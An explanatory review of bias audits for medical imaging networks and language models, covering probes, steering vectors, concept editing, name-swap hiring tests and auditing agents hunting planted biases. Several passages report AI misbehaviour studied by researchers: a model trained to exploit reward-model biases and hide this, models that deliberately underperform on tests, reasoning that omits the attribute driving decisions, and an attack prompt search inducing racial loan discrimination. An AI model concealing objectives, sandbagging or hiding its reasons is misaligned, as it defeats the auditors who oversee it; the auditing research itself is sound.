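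Glocker and colleagues then trained a multitask network to predict disease, sex and race from the same activations. The AUC for disease hardly changed, although this training might have changed the diagnoses if race were useful for predicting disease. The multitask network predicted race with an AUC about 0.17 higher than the probe had achieved on the ordinary disease network, which suggests that the ordinary network had not learned much about race.

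The researchers also looked at the directions in which the 1,024 activations varied most from patient to patient. In the ordinary disease network, the main direction separated ill patients from healthy ones, with no obvious separation by race or sex. In the multitask network, the main direction corresponded to sex, the next to disease, and the two after that to race. These directions are at right angles, like a + b and a − b in the example, so a patient's position along one is little help in predicting their position along another.

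This is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that race had little effect on most diagnoses. The scores for pleural effusion differed significantly between Black and white patients, and Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that looking at plots can miss weak relationships.

### Heat maps of important pixels

A heat map, or saliency map, colours each pixel by how much it affects the network's score. Auditors can make one by calculating how the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The map can reveal that a network relies on something in a particular place, such as a marker in the corner of the X-ray.

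Heat maps were poor at showing what networks use to predict race, because the information is spread across the image. When Gichoya and colleagues covered the areas that the maps highlighted, the AUC for predicting race fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. In most cases, networks could predict race from a ninth of the image almost as well as from the whole. If they use the overall mix of grey levels, a heat map has no particular area to highlight.

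If a heat map of a diagnosis highlights the lungs, the network may be responding to fluid there or to some feature that differs between racial groups, because the same pixels can contain both. Each map also covers only one image, so it cannot show that the network misses more disease in one group.

Sutariya and Petersen tried cropping each X-ray to a box around the lungs. At a new hospital, the AUC of a race probe fell from 0.62 to 0.59, with almost no loss of diagnostic accuracy. The average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068. At the original hospital, neither the probe's AUC nor the difference between groups fell. Cropping is easy and may be worth doing, but the gains at the new hospital were small.

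### Corrected networks at new hospitals

Encoding may still be a useful warning sign. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, varying the tasks, settings and methods for reducing bias. They probed the networks and compared the results with the gaps in missed disease. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age on the "no finding" label and 0.71 for race on effusion, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* also proposes this kind of comparison.

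The findings of Yang and colleagues are compatible with those of Glocker and colleagues, who examined whether race affects a particular network's diagnoses. Yang and colleagues compared many networks, and some other property of the training could have increased both the encoding and the gap. They also measured the gaps without matching the groups on age and disease.

Removing information about the patient's group from the network gave somewhat better evidence. In adversarial training, a second network tries to predict the group from the first network's activations, and the first network is trained to make that prediction fail. This and another correction method could close a 20-point gap between the oldest and youngest adults in the rate of missed cases of enlarged heart, with similar overall accuracy. For the "no finding" label, though, networks with smaller gaps in error rates had larger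 gaps in calibration, in line with the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

The corrections often failed at new hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the Boston networks on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but those that were fairer in Boston were not reliably fairer elsewhere. In five of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. One network trained at Stanford missed disease about equally often in women and men there. When the researchers tested it on the Boston X-rays, the rate of missed disease rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men.

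A correction that works with one hospital's scanners and patients may not work with another's, possibly because X-rays differ between hospitals in ways unrelated to disease. According to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a standard network can identify almost perfectly which dataset an image came from.

Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing a network using only data from the original hospital. Across 42 settings, choosing the network in which the probe found the least information about the patient's group led to smaller gaps at new sites than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. There is less evidence on race than on age and sex, because only the Boston and Stanford collections record race.

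### Removing race and sex from the activations

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images, and train only a small diagnostic layer on top. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* found larger differences by sex and race in the activations of one such model than in those of a network trained on CheXpert.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested whether diagnoses depend on the information about race and sex in a network's activations. They calculated the part of the activations that a simple linear formula could predict from a patient's sex, subtracted it, and retrained the diagnostic layer. They did the same for race and 22 other attributes. A probe had recovered sex with an AUC of 0.94, but removing sex reduced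 the diagnostic AUC by less than 0.001. Removing race reduced it by 0.0015, and removing heart failure, which was harder to recover than either, reduced it by 0.018. The average gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups was 0.071 before they removed race and 0.070 afterwards.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, removed age, sex and race together and found a larger effect, though mainly for age. The underdiagnosis gap between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 16.7 points to 5.4 in one model and from 13.6 to 10.1 in another. The gap between Black and white patients fell from 9.5 points to 4.4 in the first model, but this change was too uncertain to count as a finding. In the second model, that gap barely changed.

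Kim and colleagues had found that removing age and two heart conditions did not generally narrow age gaps. Their result probably differs from Askari and Golnari's partly because the studies used different measures. Kim and colleagues compared the AUC in each group, which does not depend on a threshold, whereas Askari and Golnari counted missed disease at a fixed threshold, and that count can change when one group's scores shift.

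In both studies, more flexible probes still recovered sex after the removal, with an AUC of 0.97 in one and up to 0.99 in the other, so a more complex diagnostic layer could still use the remaining information. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Sun, Li and Sun, 2026) reports a 59% reduction in demographic structure with a slight loss of accuracy. Even with better removal, an auditor would still have to check how much disease the network misses in each group.

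Several earlier findings have held up. Networks can predict race from chest X-rays, and an attribute can be easy to recover without much affecting the diagnosis. Rates of missed disease also still differ between patient groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found a difference of about 20 points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. The claim that networks miss disease in Black patients because they recognise race has much weaker support. Sutariya and Petersen interpret the results of Glocker and colleagues as showing that this happens only slightly, if at all.

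### Biased labels

All of these error rates depend on labels that may be wrong. In the large collections, software usually extracts the labels from radiologists' written reports. Suppose 100 patients in one group are ill, and their doctors recorded the disease in only 75. A network that reproduces the records perfectly will miss 25 ill patients, but an auditor who uses the same records will count no errors. Inspecting the weights won't reveal the problem, because training would have produced the same weights if those 25 patients had been healthy. Resampling doesn't correct the labels.

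Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that their labels may contain this bias, since doctors already underdiagnose some of the same groups. The software that extracts labels from the radiology reports may also make more mistakes for some groups than for others.

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, tested how mislabelling patients in one group affects a network. They took medical images with reliable labels, marked a random 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy, and trained networks on them. When group membership was hard to identify from the images, the mislabelling did no significant harm, because the network had to apply much the same rule to everyone and most of the labels were correct. When the group was easy to identify, the network could learn a separate, wrong rule for it, and accuracy for that group tended to fall. Age, race and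 sex are easy to identify from chest X-rays, so it matters whether a network encodes them, even if a test against the hospital's own records shows no disparity.

If the labels are biased, removing the group information might help patients but appear to make the network worse. Jones and Glocker prove that if the test data have the same bias as the training data, removing information that the network would otherwise use must reduce its ability to predict the labels. A hospital that checked a corrected network against its own flawed records could therefore reject the better network. Biased labels can also lead a hospital to choose the wrong threshold, which can harm one group or all of them, according to *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a study of mammograms.

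To find biased labels, an auditor needs outside-the-box access to the original images and reports. Independent radiologists could reread a sample of X-rays from each group without seeing the first diagnosis. For disease that does not show clearly on them, the auditor would need a CT scan or the patient's later medical records.

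## Language models judging applicants: changing gender and race inside the network

A probe can show that a network's activations carry information about race, but not that the decision depends on that information. A more direct test is to change the activations and see whether the decision changes. Researchers have run this test on language models, the networks behind chatbots, in simulated decisions about loans, jobs and university places.

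A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of activations for each token at every layer. It then outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A bank could write out an applicant's details as text, ask the model for a one-word judgement of credit risk, and compare the probabilities of "Good" and "Bad".

The usual bias audit of such a model is a name-swapping test, which needs only black-box access. The auditor submits each application twice under different names and compares the results. The method comes from studies of human employers. As Gao, Jiang and Yan recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.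 The test is much cheaper to run on a language model, but the auditor still has to choose the names, and many other words in an application hint at gender or race.

### Extracting a gender vector

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, change the gender signal inside the model instead of in the text. Their audit has six steps, and the first three require no access to the model's internals. The auditor first describes how the model will be used, for example by a bank that wants each loan applicant rated "Good" or "Bad". The auditor then sets a requirement, here that the prediction should not change with gender, and writes a template that turns each applicant's record into text. The auditor fills the template's gender field with "unknown".

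In the fourth step, the auditor extracts a steering vector, a direction in the activations that represents gender. The auditor starts with sentences written by ChatGPT that reflect common gender stereotypes and need not involve loans, and scores each one by the difference between the probabilities the model assigns to femaleness and maleness. The auditor then records the activations for each sentence, subtracts the average for neutral sentences, and combines the results, giving the most weight to sentences with extreme scores. This produces one candidate direction per layer. The auditor uses a second batch of sentences to find the layer where the direction best tracks the scores.

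The auditor also uses the second batch to set the vector's length, dividing the spread of the sentences along the direction by the spread of their scores. The result, k, is the distance along the direction that corresponds to one unit of score. Since scores can run from −1 to 1, pushing a neutral input by one unit should take it to about the most feminine signal the model produces.

### One loan applicant

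The fifth step applies the vector to each applicant:

$$h' = (h - \rho\,\hat{v}) + \lambda v, \qquad \rho = (h - \bar{h}_o)\cdot\hat{v}$$

Here h is the list of activations for the applicant, h̄ₒ is the average for neutral sentences, v̂ is the gender direction with length one, and v is the same direction with length k. ρ measures how far h lies on the feminine side of neutral. Subtracting ρv̂ moves h to a neutral point, and λ sets how far the auditor then moves it toward the feminine side, or toward the masculine side if λ is negative.

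Suppose a layer has two activations, where a real one has thousands. The gender direction v̂ is (0.6, 0.8), k is 1 and the neutral average is (1, 1). An applicant's text produces activations of (2.1, 0.8), which differ from the average by (1.1, −0.2), so ρ is 0.6 × 1.1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.5. The gender field was "unknown", but something else in the profile, perhaps the job, produced a slightly feminine signal. Subtracting 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) gives the neutral point (1.8, 0.4). Suppose also that for activations (a, b), the later layers give "Bad" a probability of 0.6 − 0.15a + 0.05b.

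| λ | Activations | Probability of "Bad" |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (1.2, −0.4) | 40% |
| 0 | (1.8, 0.4) | 35% |
| 1 | (2.4, 1.2) | 30% |

In the sixth step, the auditor fits a straight line to the output against λ. The slope is the sensitivity score. Here it is −5 percentage points per unit of λ, so a more feminine signal makes the applicant look like a safer borrower. Cyberey and colleagues use eleven values of λ and average over all applicants. The model meets the requirement if the average slope is close enough to zero, and the auditor has to choose how close is enough.

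### Four simulated decisions

Cyberey and colleagues tested three general-purpose models, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, along with similar models further trained on legal, financial or medical text. All are small open-weight models, meaning their developers publish the weights.

The credit task used records of 1,000 German loan applicants, each with 20 variables. In the admissions task, the models judged university applicants from a first name, grades, student clubs and recommendation letters. The medical task used exam questions that mention a patient's sex or ethnicity. In the judicial task, the only evidence was something the defendant had said, in either the dialect African American Language or mainstream English. The models had to convict or acquit and, in a separate question, choose between life imprisonment and the death penalty.

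On admissions and medicine, steering and ordinary black-box tests both usually found gaps of less than one point. This is some evidence that steering does not produce a large gap on every task. On credit, the methods often disagreed. The table is in percentage points, and a negative number means that women had a lower predicted chance of being a bad risk.

| Model | Stated gender changed | Steering | Strongly gendered names |
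|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 or −1.78 | −1.17 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3 | +1.10 | −3.66 | −1.84 |

The researchers print both figures for Qwen in the first column, apparently because they switched two columns in one of their tables. Steering showed less bias in Qwen than the ordinary test did, whichever figure is used. It showed much more bias in Llama, and an auditor who changed only the stated gender might well have passed that model. For Fin-Llama3, the finance model, the two tests showed bias in opposite directions.

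The names test in the last column checks whether altering the activations might itself have caused the gap. The researchers left the activations alone, removed the gender field and inserted a first name from US birth records. Llama's predictions still differed by 4.26 points between strongly feminine and strongly masculine names, so ordinary text can produce a gap in the same direction as steering did. The names also helped to confirm what the vector represents. The larger the share of girls among babies with a given name, the further the name tended to lie towards the feminine end, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.82.

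But the −4.26 comes only from names with the most extreme sex ratios in the birth records. When the researchers added names for which up to about a tenth of the babies were of the other sex, Llama's gap shrank to 1.26 points. An auditor could have run the names test with black-box access alone. Steering's contribution was to give the researchers a reason to keep looking after the first test had found almost nothing.

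### Problems with the score

The steering and names columns use different units, so their figures are less alike than they look. The names figure is the whole difference between women and men. The steering figure is the change per unit of λ, and the masculine and feminine ends are two units apart, so Llama's fitted line falls by about 10 points from one end to the other. The names test therefore supports the direction of the steering result better than its size.

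The score also depends on k. If a different batch of sentences had given k = 2 in the worked example, the same network would have scored −10 instead of −5. This makes it hard to set a pass mark that means the same thing for two models. Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that the sentences they used for scaling may not resemble the inputs in a real audit.

The choice of vector made a large difference for Saul-7B, the legal model. With a race vector from dialect texts, its conviction score was 19.66, meaning that a stronger Black signal made conviction more likely. With a vector from texts in which people wrote as themselves and as someone of another race, the score was 4.62. The researchers think the scores differ because the two vectors came from different layers and had different scales. Both scores suggest some dependence on race, but a regulator could hardly treat them as the same finding.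 For the other three models on this task, the two vectors gave scores within about half a point of each other.

The race results also have no check as good as the names test. When the researchers stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted Black defendants less often, by 6 to 15 points, but steering towards the Black end raised convictions in all four. Changing only the dialect moved the conviction rate by less than 3 points, and the direction varied between models. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the tests conflict because the models often associate a dialect sentence with a different group from the one it is labelled with. A vector made from dialect texts may also capture informality or slang along with race. The results leave it unclear whether being Black would make a real defendant more or less likely to be convicted.

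Another assumption is that a concept lies along a straight line in the activations, but some features need more than one dimension. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight-line steering with steering along the curved set of activations that a model produces naturally. Straight-line steering can move activations outside that set, and the output may then reflect a state that the model never reaches in use. An auditor can check for this by comparing the altered activations with the normal variation between inputs, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does. Steering vectors also vary widely when they are computed from only 5 to 30 randomly chosen examples, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026).

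Cyberey and colleagues checked whether steering also affected how the model used other factors in the credit decision. They calculated the share of the variation in predictions that each main factor, such as credit history, explained by itself. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while inserting names changed them by up to 0.07. The gender vector therefore seems to have left the model's use of the other factors mostly unchanged.

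### Whether real applicants would experience the effect

Steering can show that a decision would change if the gender signal changed by a certain amount, but not that real applications differ by that amount. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) makes the related point that changing an answer by adding a vector is weak evidence about what the model normally computes from.

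In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) of the Bank of England gave Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight model from Google, 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name. The model approved 27.3% of the applications with white names and 27.1% of those with Black names. The researchers then calculated the average difference between its activations for Black and white names, and added multiples of that difference, up to 40 times, to the activations for 32 approved applications with white names. In the middle layers, adding the largest multiple turned almost all of the approvals into refusals. Subtracting the difference from the activations for approved applications with Black names had little effect.

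Swapping a name moves the activations by about one such difference on average, so a shift of 40 times that size is far larger than a name swap produces. The pattern also varied between models. In Qwen2.5-14B, applications with Black names were more sensitive, and Llama-3.1-8B stopped giving coherent answers. As a control, the researchers used differences between names of the same race, which changed far fewer decisions. But those differences were also much smaller, so multiplying them by 40 produced a smaller shift, which may explain part of the contrast.

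An auditor could better estimate the effect on real applicants by measuring where their applications fall along the vector. Suppose that at the toy bank, women's applications averaged 0.1 along the gender vector and men's averaged −0.1. A slope of −5 would then predict a gap of one point between the two groups.

The internal signal can still matter if a change in the prompt's wording makes the model use it. Tripathy and Buckmann had a second language model search for instructions that would lower approvals for Black names without mentioning race. With the most effective instructions, which were to consider the applicant's overall presentation, including "name and regional markers", the underwriting model approved 38% of applications with white names and 10% of those with Black names. The least effective of the four searches produced a gap of only 2 percentage points. These instructions came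 from a deliberate attack, though a careless lender might conceivably write something similar.

### Realistic job details and unstated reasons

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports bias in language models' hiring decisions without any attack on the models. The researchers gave the models real résumés from IT workers, changing only the candidate's name and pronouns. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate, in one of four wordings. With a short, generic prompt, the gaps in interview rates by race and gender were close to zero. The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and text from the company's careers page, and in some tests an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

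These details produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap, for example, grew from 2 points to 11. The gaps stayed about the same size when passages praising diversity, an obvious possible cause, were removed from the careers page of Meta, the owner of Facebook.

The details also interacted in ways that would be hard to predict. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they read Meta's text and answered only yes or no. Asking for brief reasoning first removed the gap, and adding the top-10% instruction brought it back. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that last test, because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.)

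Removing names would not have solved the problem. When the researchers replaced names with membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The tests covered one occupation and usually had no detailed job description, so they do not closely match a real hiring process.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal any of this. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed, and found no mention of either in its reasoning. In one case, they submitted the same military IT specialist's résumé under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. The model accepted Williams on the grounds that government experience was transferable, and rejected Baker partly for a lack of experience in modern technology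 companies. Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own, so an auditor would notice the problem only by comparing the two.

Other tests found that reasoning sometimes does mention the attribute. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for biases that seven models' reasoning leaves out, using the same résumés along with loan and university applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence said that the applicant belonged to a minority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. For some other combinations of model and attribute, the reasoning cited the attribute in more than 30% of such cases, and the researchers did not count the bias as hidden. Written reasoning can therefore reveal a bias, but the lack of any mention is poor evidence that a model is unbiased.

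### Editing race and gender out of the activations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the gaps from inside the model. Their method, affine concept editing, resembles the neutral point in the steering audit, except that it leaves every applicant there. The researchers first averaged the activations for each group, using an existing set of artificial decision scenarios. They subtracted one group's average from the other's, divided each entry by its standard deviation, and rescaled the result to length one. This gave a direction u. They then calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u, and moved every input to it:

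$$h' = h - (h\cdot u - b)\,u$$

In the worked example, u is (0.6, 0.8) and the applicant's position along it is 0.6 × 2.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.9. If b is 1.4, the edit subtracts 0.5u and moves the applicant to (1.8, 0.4), the same neutral point as before. The researchers made this edit for race and gender together, at every layer and for every token. A simpler edit that set the position to zero badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

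The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also worked for the college test, although the race direction came from other data. This suggests that the models were responding to race there, and not just to the colleges' prestige.

The table shows the loss of general ability, measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. It also shows the share of candidates each model accepted in the realistic hiring test.

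| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias, which seems doubtful for Gemma-3 12B. If the acceptance rates of two equally large groups differ by 12 points and the edit brings both to some rate in between, the overall rate can change by at most 6 points. The overall rate rose by 13.5 points, so the edit probably also made the model more lenient in general. An employer might not want that, even if the leniency applied equally to everyone.

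Editing has worked less well in other studies. Nguyen and Tan, whose work Karvonen and Marks cite, removed about half of the racial bias in two smaller models, and their edit carried over poorly to different prompts. In *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), a study of models that recommend books and films, removing the gender direction made the recommendations for men and women differ more.

Karvonen and Marks could make these edits only in open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their commercial models, so the researchers could measure the gaps in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini but could not look for the cause or try the remedy. They also explored whether they could use the internals of open models to predict which ones would become biased in realistic tests. They found hints of a relationship but had too few models to confirm it, and their attempts to predict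 which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

### Newer models and the direction of the bias

Hiring tests from 2026 mostly found smaller gaps than Karvonen and Marks did. Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 pairs of applications through each of 14 models, asking for a yes or no on whether to offer the applicant a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. The largest gap was 3.01 points, in Llama-3.1-8B, while GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had none. Most of the later models also favoured women.

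The pattern for gender extends beyond English. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on résumés in Japanese. Women scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, and an instruction to ignore gender made no significant difference. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the gap, but this was almost certain because the paired résumés differed only in the name. Real résumés contain other clues to gender. GPT-4o refused 42% of requests in which a placeholder replaced the name, a practical problem for employers who want to anonymise applications.

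*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and emergency medical cases. None of its 36 planned comparisons showed a significant gap after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 points.

The researchers also found that name-swapping tests are fragile. When the models ranked four identical applications with different names, they declared a tie every time. They did the same when only a hobby differed, so the ties were not specific to race. When asked what such a request was for, the models usually described a test of fairness or bias. When the applications differed in quality, the advantage of being listed first was at least as large as any racial difference the researchers measured, though the comparison is uncertain.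 In one side test, a gap of 0.32 points arose because the two groups had received different applications. It fell to 0.01 when the researchers compared the same ones.

Differences in method help explain why studies disagree about who benefits. *AgentFairBench* (2026) summarises earlier audits, including one in which names associated with Black women received the least favourable advice. The age of the models is another likely reason. Gao and colleagues suggest that older models reproduced the preferences in their training text and that later training by developers overcorrected. This explanation fits their results, but they did not test it, and they had only one model from before 2024.

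An audit's result also depends on what the model is asked. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models from 2023 and 2024 were more likely to hire women and rated them as better qualified, yet most recommended paying them less. Testing only hiring or only pay would have led to opposite conclusions about which gender the models favoured. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the wording of the job advertisement can also change the result. The way the auditor conveys identity can change it too. In the judicial task, stating a defendant's race and steering the model towards it gave opposite answers.

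The small gaps in newer models are encouraging, but they do not overturn the findings of Karvonen and Marks. Vohra and Ravikiran used deliberately minimal prompts, and Gao and colleagues supplied little about each job beyond the company, title and location. Older models also looked fair under those conditions, but showed bias when Karvonen and Marks added the careers page.

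## Medical language models with a planted bias: whether auditors can find it

Cyberey and colleagues extracted a gender vector because they had already decided to test for gender. The auditor of a medical model may not know which bias to look for. The model might treat patients differently by sex, age, race or something nobody has thought to check, and only for certain diseases or drugs, so testing every combination is impractical. Tools that examine the model's internals could in principle show the auditor which combination to test. In tests so far, they have helped with some biases and misled auditors on others.

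### Why auditors practise on planted flaws

If an auditor reports no bias in an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether the model was fair or the auditor missed something, because there is no complete list of the model's biases to check the report against. Researchers therefore deliberately train a flaw into a model and give the model to an auditor who does not know what the flaw is. They call this a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies used in biology. Because the researchers know what the flaw is, they can score the audit and repeat it with different tools.

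In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran what they called an auditing game with human auditors. They trained a language model to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Inspecting the model's internals with sparse autoencoders was one method that worked, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026). In another 2025 game, black-box access was not enough for auditors to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

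Four teams are too few to compare many tools, and people who have learned the answer cannot audit the same model again. More recent studies therefore use an auditing agent, a language model that prompts the model under audit and writes a conclusion from its replies.

### Three planted biases

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted demographic biases in copies of Llama-3.1-8B, giving each copy one of three biases. Llama-3.1-8B was also one of the small models that Cyberey and colleagues had tested.

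| Patients affected | Planted behaviour | Rate in the original model | Rate required | Copies that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Diagnose rheumatoid arthritis | 4% | 75% | 59 of 162 |
| Aged 19, 23 or 28 | Choose aggressive treatment | 30% | 60% | 43 of 279 |
| Asian | Choose a low dose or mild drug | 26% | 60% | 61 of 162 |

For each bias, a commercial language model wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions in the style of medical exams. In 1,500 of them, the patient belonged to the affected group, and training rewarded the biased answer. In the other 500, the patient was outside the group, and training rewarded the clinically correct answer. The biased answer was also correct in half of the 1,500. If the two answers had always matched, a copy could have done well without using the patient's group, and if they had never matched, it would have lost much of its medical knowledge.

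The researchers trained the copies only to pick an answer, without showing them any reasoning. They therefore had not written the explanations the copies gave when later asked to think step by step.

To pass, a copy also could not choose the biased answer too often for patients outside the targeted group. The limit was 5% of the questions about men, or 30% of those about older or non-Asian patients. The second limit is looser because aggressive treatment or a low dose is quite often correct. In all, 163 of 603 copies passed. The researchers trained these copies in different ways but planted only three different biases in them, so any claim that one kind of bias is easier to find than another is based on three cases.

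### The audit and its tools

The auditing agent knew only that it was examining a medical model that might be biased. It started with ten of the model's answers: three about patients in the affected group, two in which the patient's group had been switched, and five to general medical questions. The share of correct answers was similar in all three sets, so the agent could not find the bias just by studying the mistakes.

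The auditor then had up to 15 turns and 40,000 tokens of output. It could use a turn to question the model, including with clinical cases it made up. At the end it gave a verdict and described the bias, and another language model scored the description from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the actual bias. Wang and colleagues ran three audits of each copy and averaged the scores. They repeated the audits with each of three internal tools, and each request for a tool's output used two turns.

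Honesty steering adds a vector to the model's activations, as in the loan audits, but the vector represents honesty instead of gender. The researchers calculated it from the difference between the model's activations when it plays an honest character and when it plays an untruthful one. The agent sees the steered reply next to the ordinary one. The researchers hope the steered reply will include what the model normally leaves out.

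The Jacobian lens translates activations into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For activations h at some layer, it calculates

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(Jh)\big), \qquad J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h}\right]$$

J measures how much a small change in each activation changes the final-layer activations at the same or later points in the text, averaged over a thousand texts. W is the table the model uses to convert final-layer activations into a score for every token. The other two operations only rescale values.

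Suppose a layer has two activations, a and b. On average, raising a by one adds 3 to the score of "Asian" and 1 to the score of "dose", while raising b by one adds 2 to the score of "dose" and leaves "Asian" unchanged. If a question produces a = 2 and b = 1, then "Asian" scores 6 and "dose" scores 4. The lens computes a score like this for every token in the vocabulary and lists the highest-scoring ones, which are roughly the words the model is inclined to use at some point, even if it never does.

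In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. It answered 8, and the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" signal with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. So the lens can detect a concept that the model uses to produce its answer. In its basic form, it covers only concepts that fit in a single token, which makes it harder to use for multi-token phrases like "rheumatoid arthritis".

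A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of features. It may have many thousands of features, but only a few are active at a time, and each ideally stands for one recognisable concept. Another language model labels each feature after reading the passages that activate it most. These labels can mislead when the subject changes. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found that a feature labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was active on heart valve replacements in hospital notes. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote new labels from clinical notes, and showed the agent the 50 most active features for each question and each response.

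### What the auditing agent found

Race was the easiest bias to find and age the hardest. All three tools raised the agent's score on the race models. On the age models, honesty steering lowered the score by 0.21, a small drop on this scale.

The main reason for the difference seems to be how often the models' written reasoning mentioned their biases. When a race model gave the biased answer, its reasoning cited the patient's being Asian 79% of the time on average. The figure was 44% for the gender models and 9% for the age models. Without internal tools, the agent did better on models whose reasoning mentioned the bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. Some of that correlation may reflect other differences between the three biases, but it makes sense that an auditor who can read the reasoning does well when it reveals the bias.

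Disappointingly, the internal tools helped on race, the bias the agent was already best at finding without them. An auditor needs these tools most when the written reasoning leaves the bias out, as it nearly always did for age.

In one of the ten observations, the Jacobian lens helped the agent identify the bias. The task was to choose the first dose of a drug for a 35-year-old Asian man. The model chose the lowest dose offered, reasoning that genetic differences might affect his metabolism because he was from Asia. The lens output included "Asians" and "ethnicity", along with "dosage", "minimal" and "smaller". With this list, the agent correctly described the bias as underdosing, and its average score was 4.44. Without it, the agent wrote vaguely of dangerous departures from standard care and averaged 3.44. The model's written reasoning had already mentioned race, so the lens mostly helped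 the agent work out what the model did to these patients.

Honesty steering failed badly on one of the age models. Without tools, the agent noticed the model's tendency to pick the most aggressive intervention and scored 3.11. With steering, it scored 1.00 in every run. It was misled by one steered reply, which invented a lithium prescription for a patient taking valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. The agent guessed that the model tended to link bipolar disorder to lithium, spent its whole budget on this idea in one run, and never tested the effect of the patient's age.

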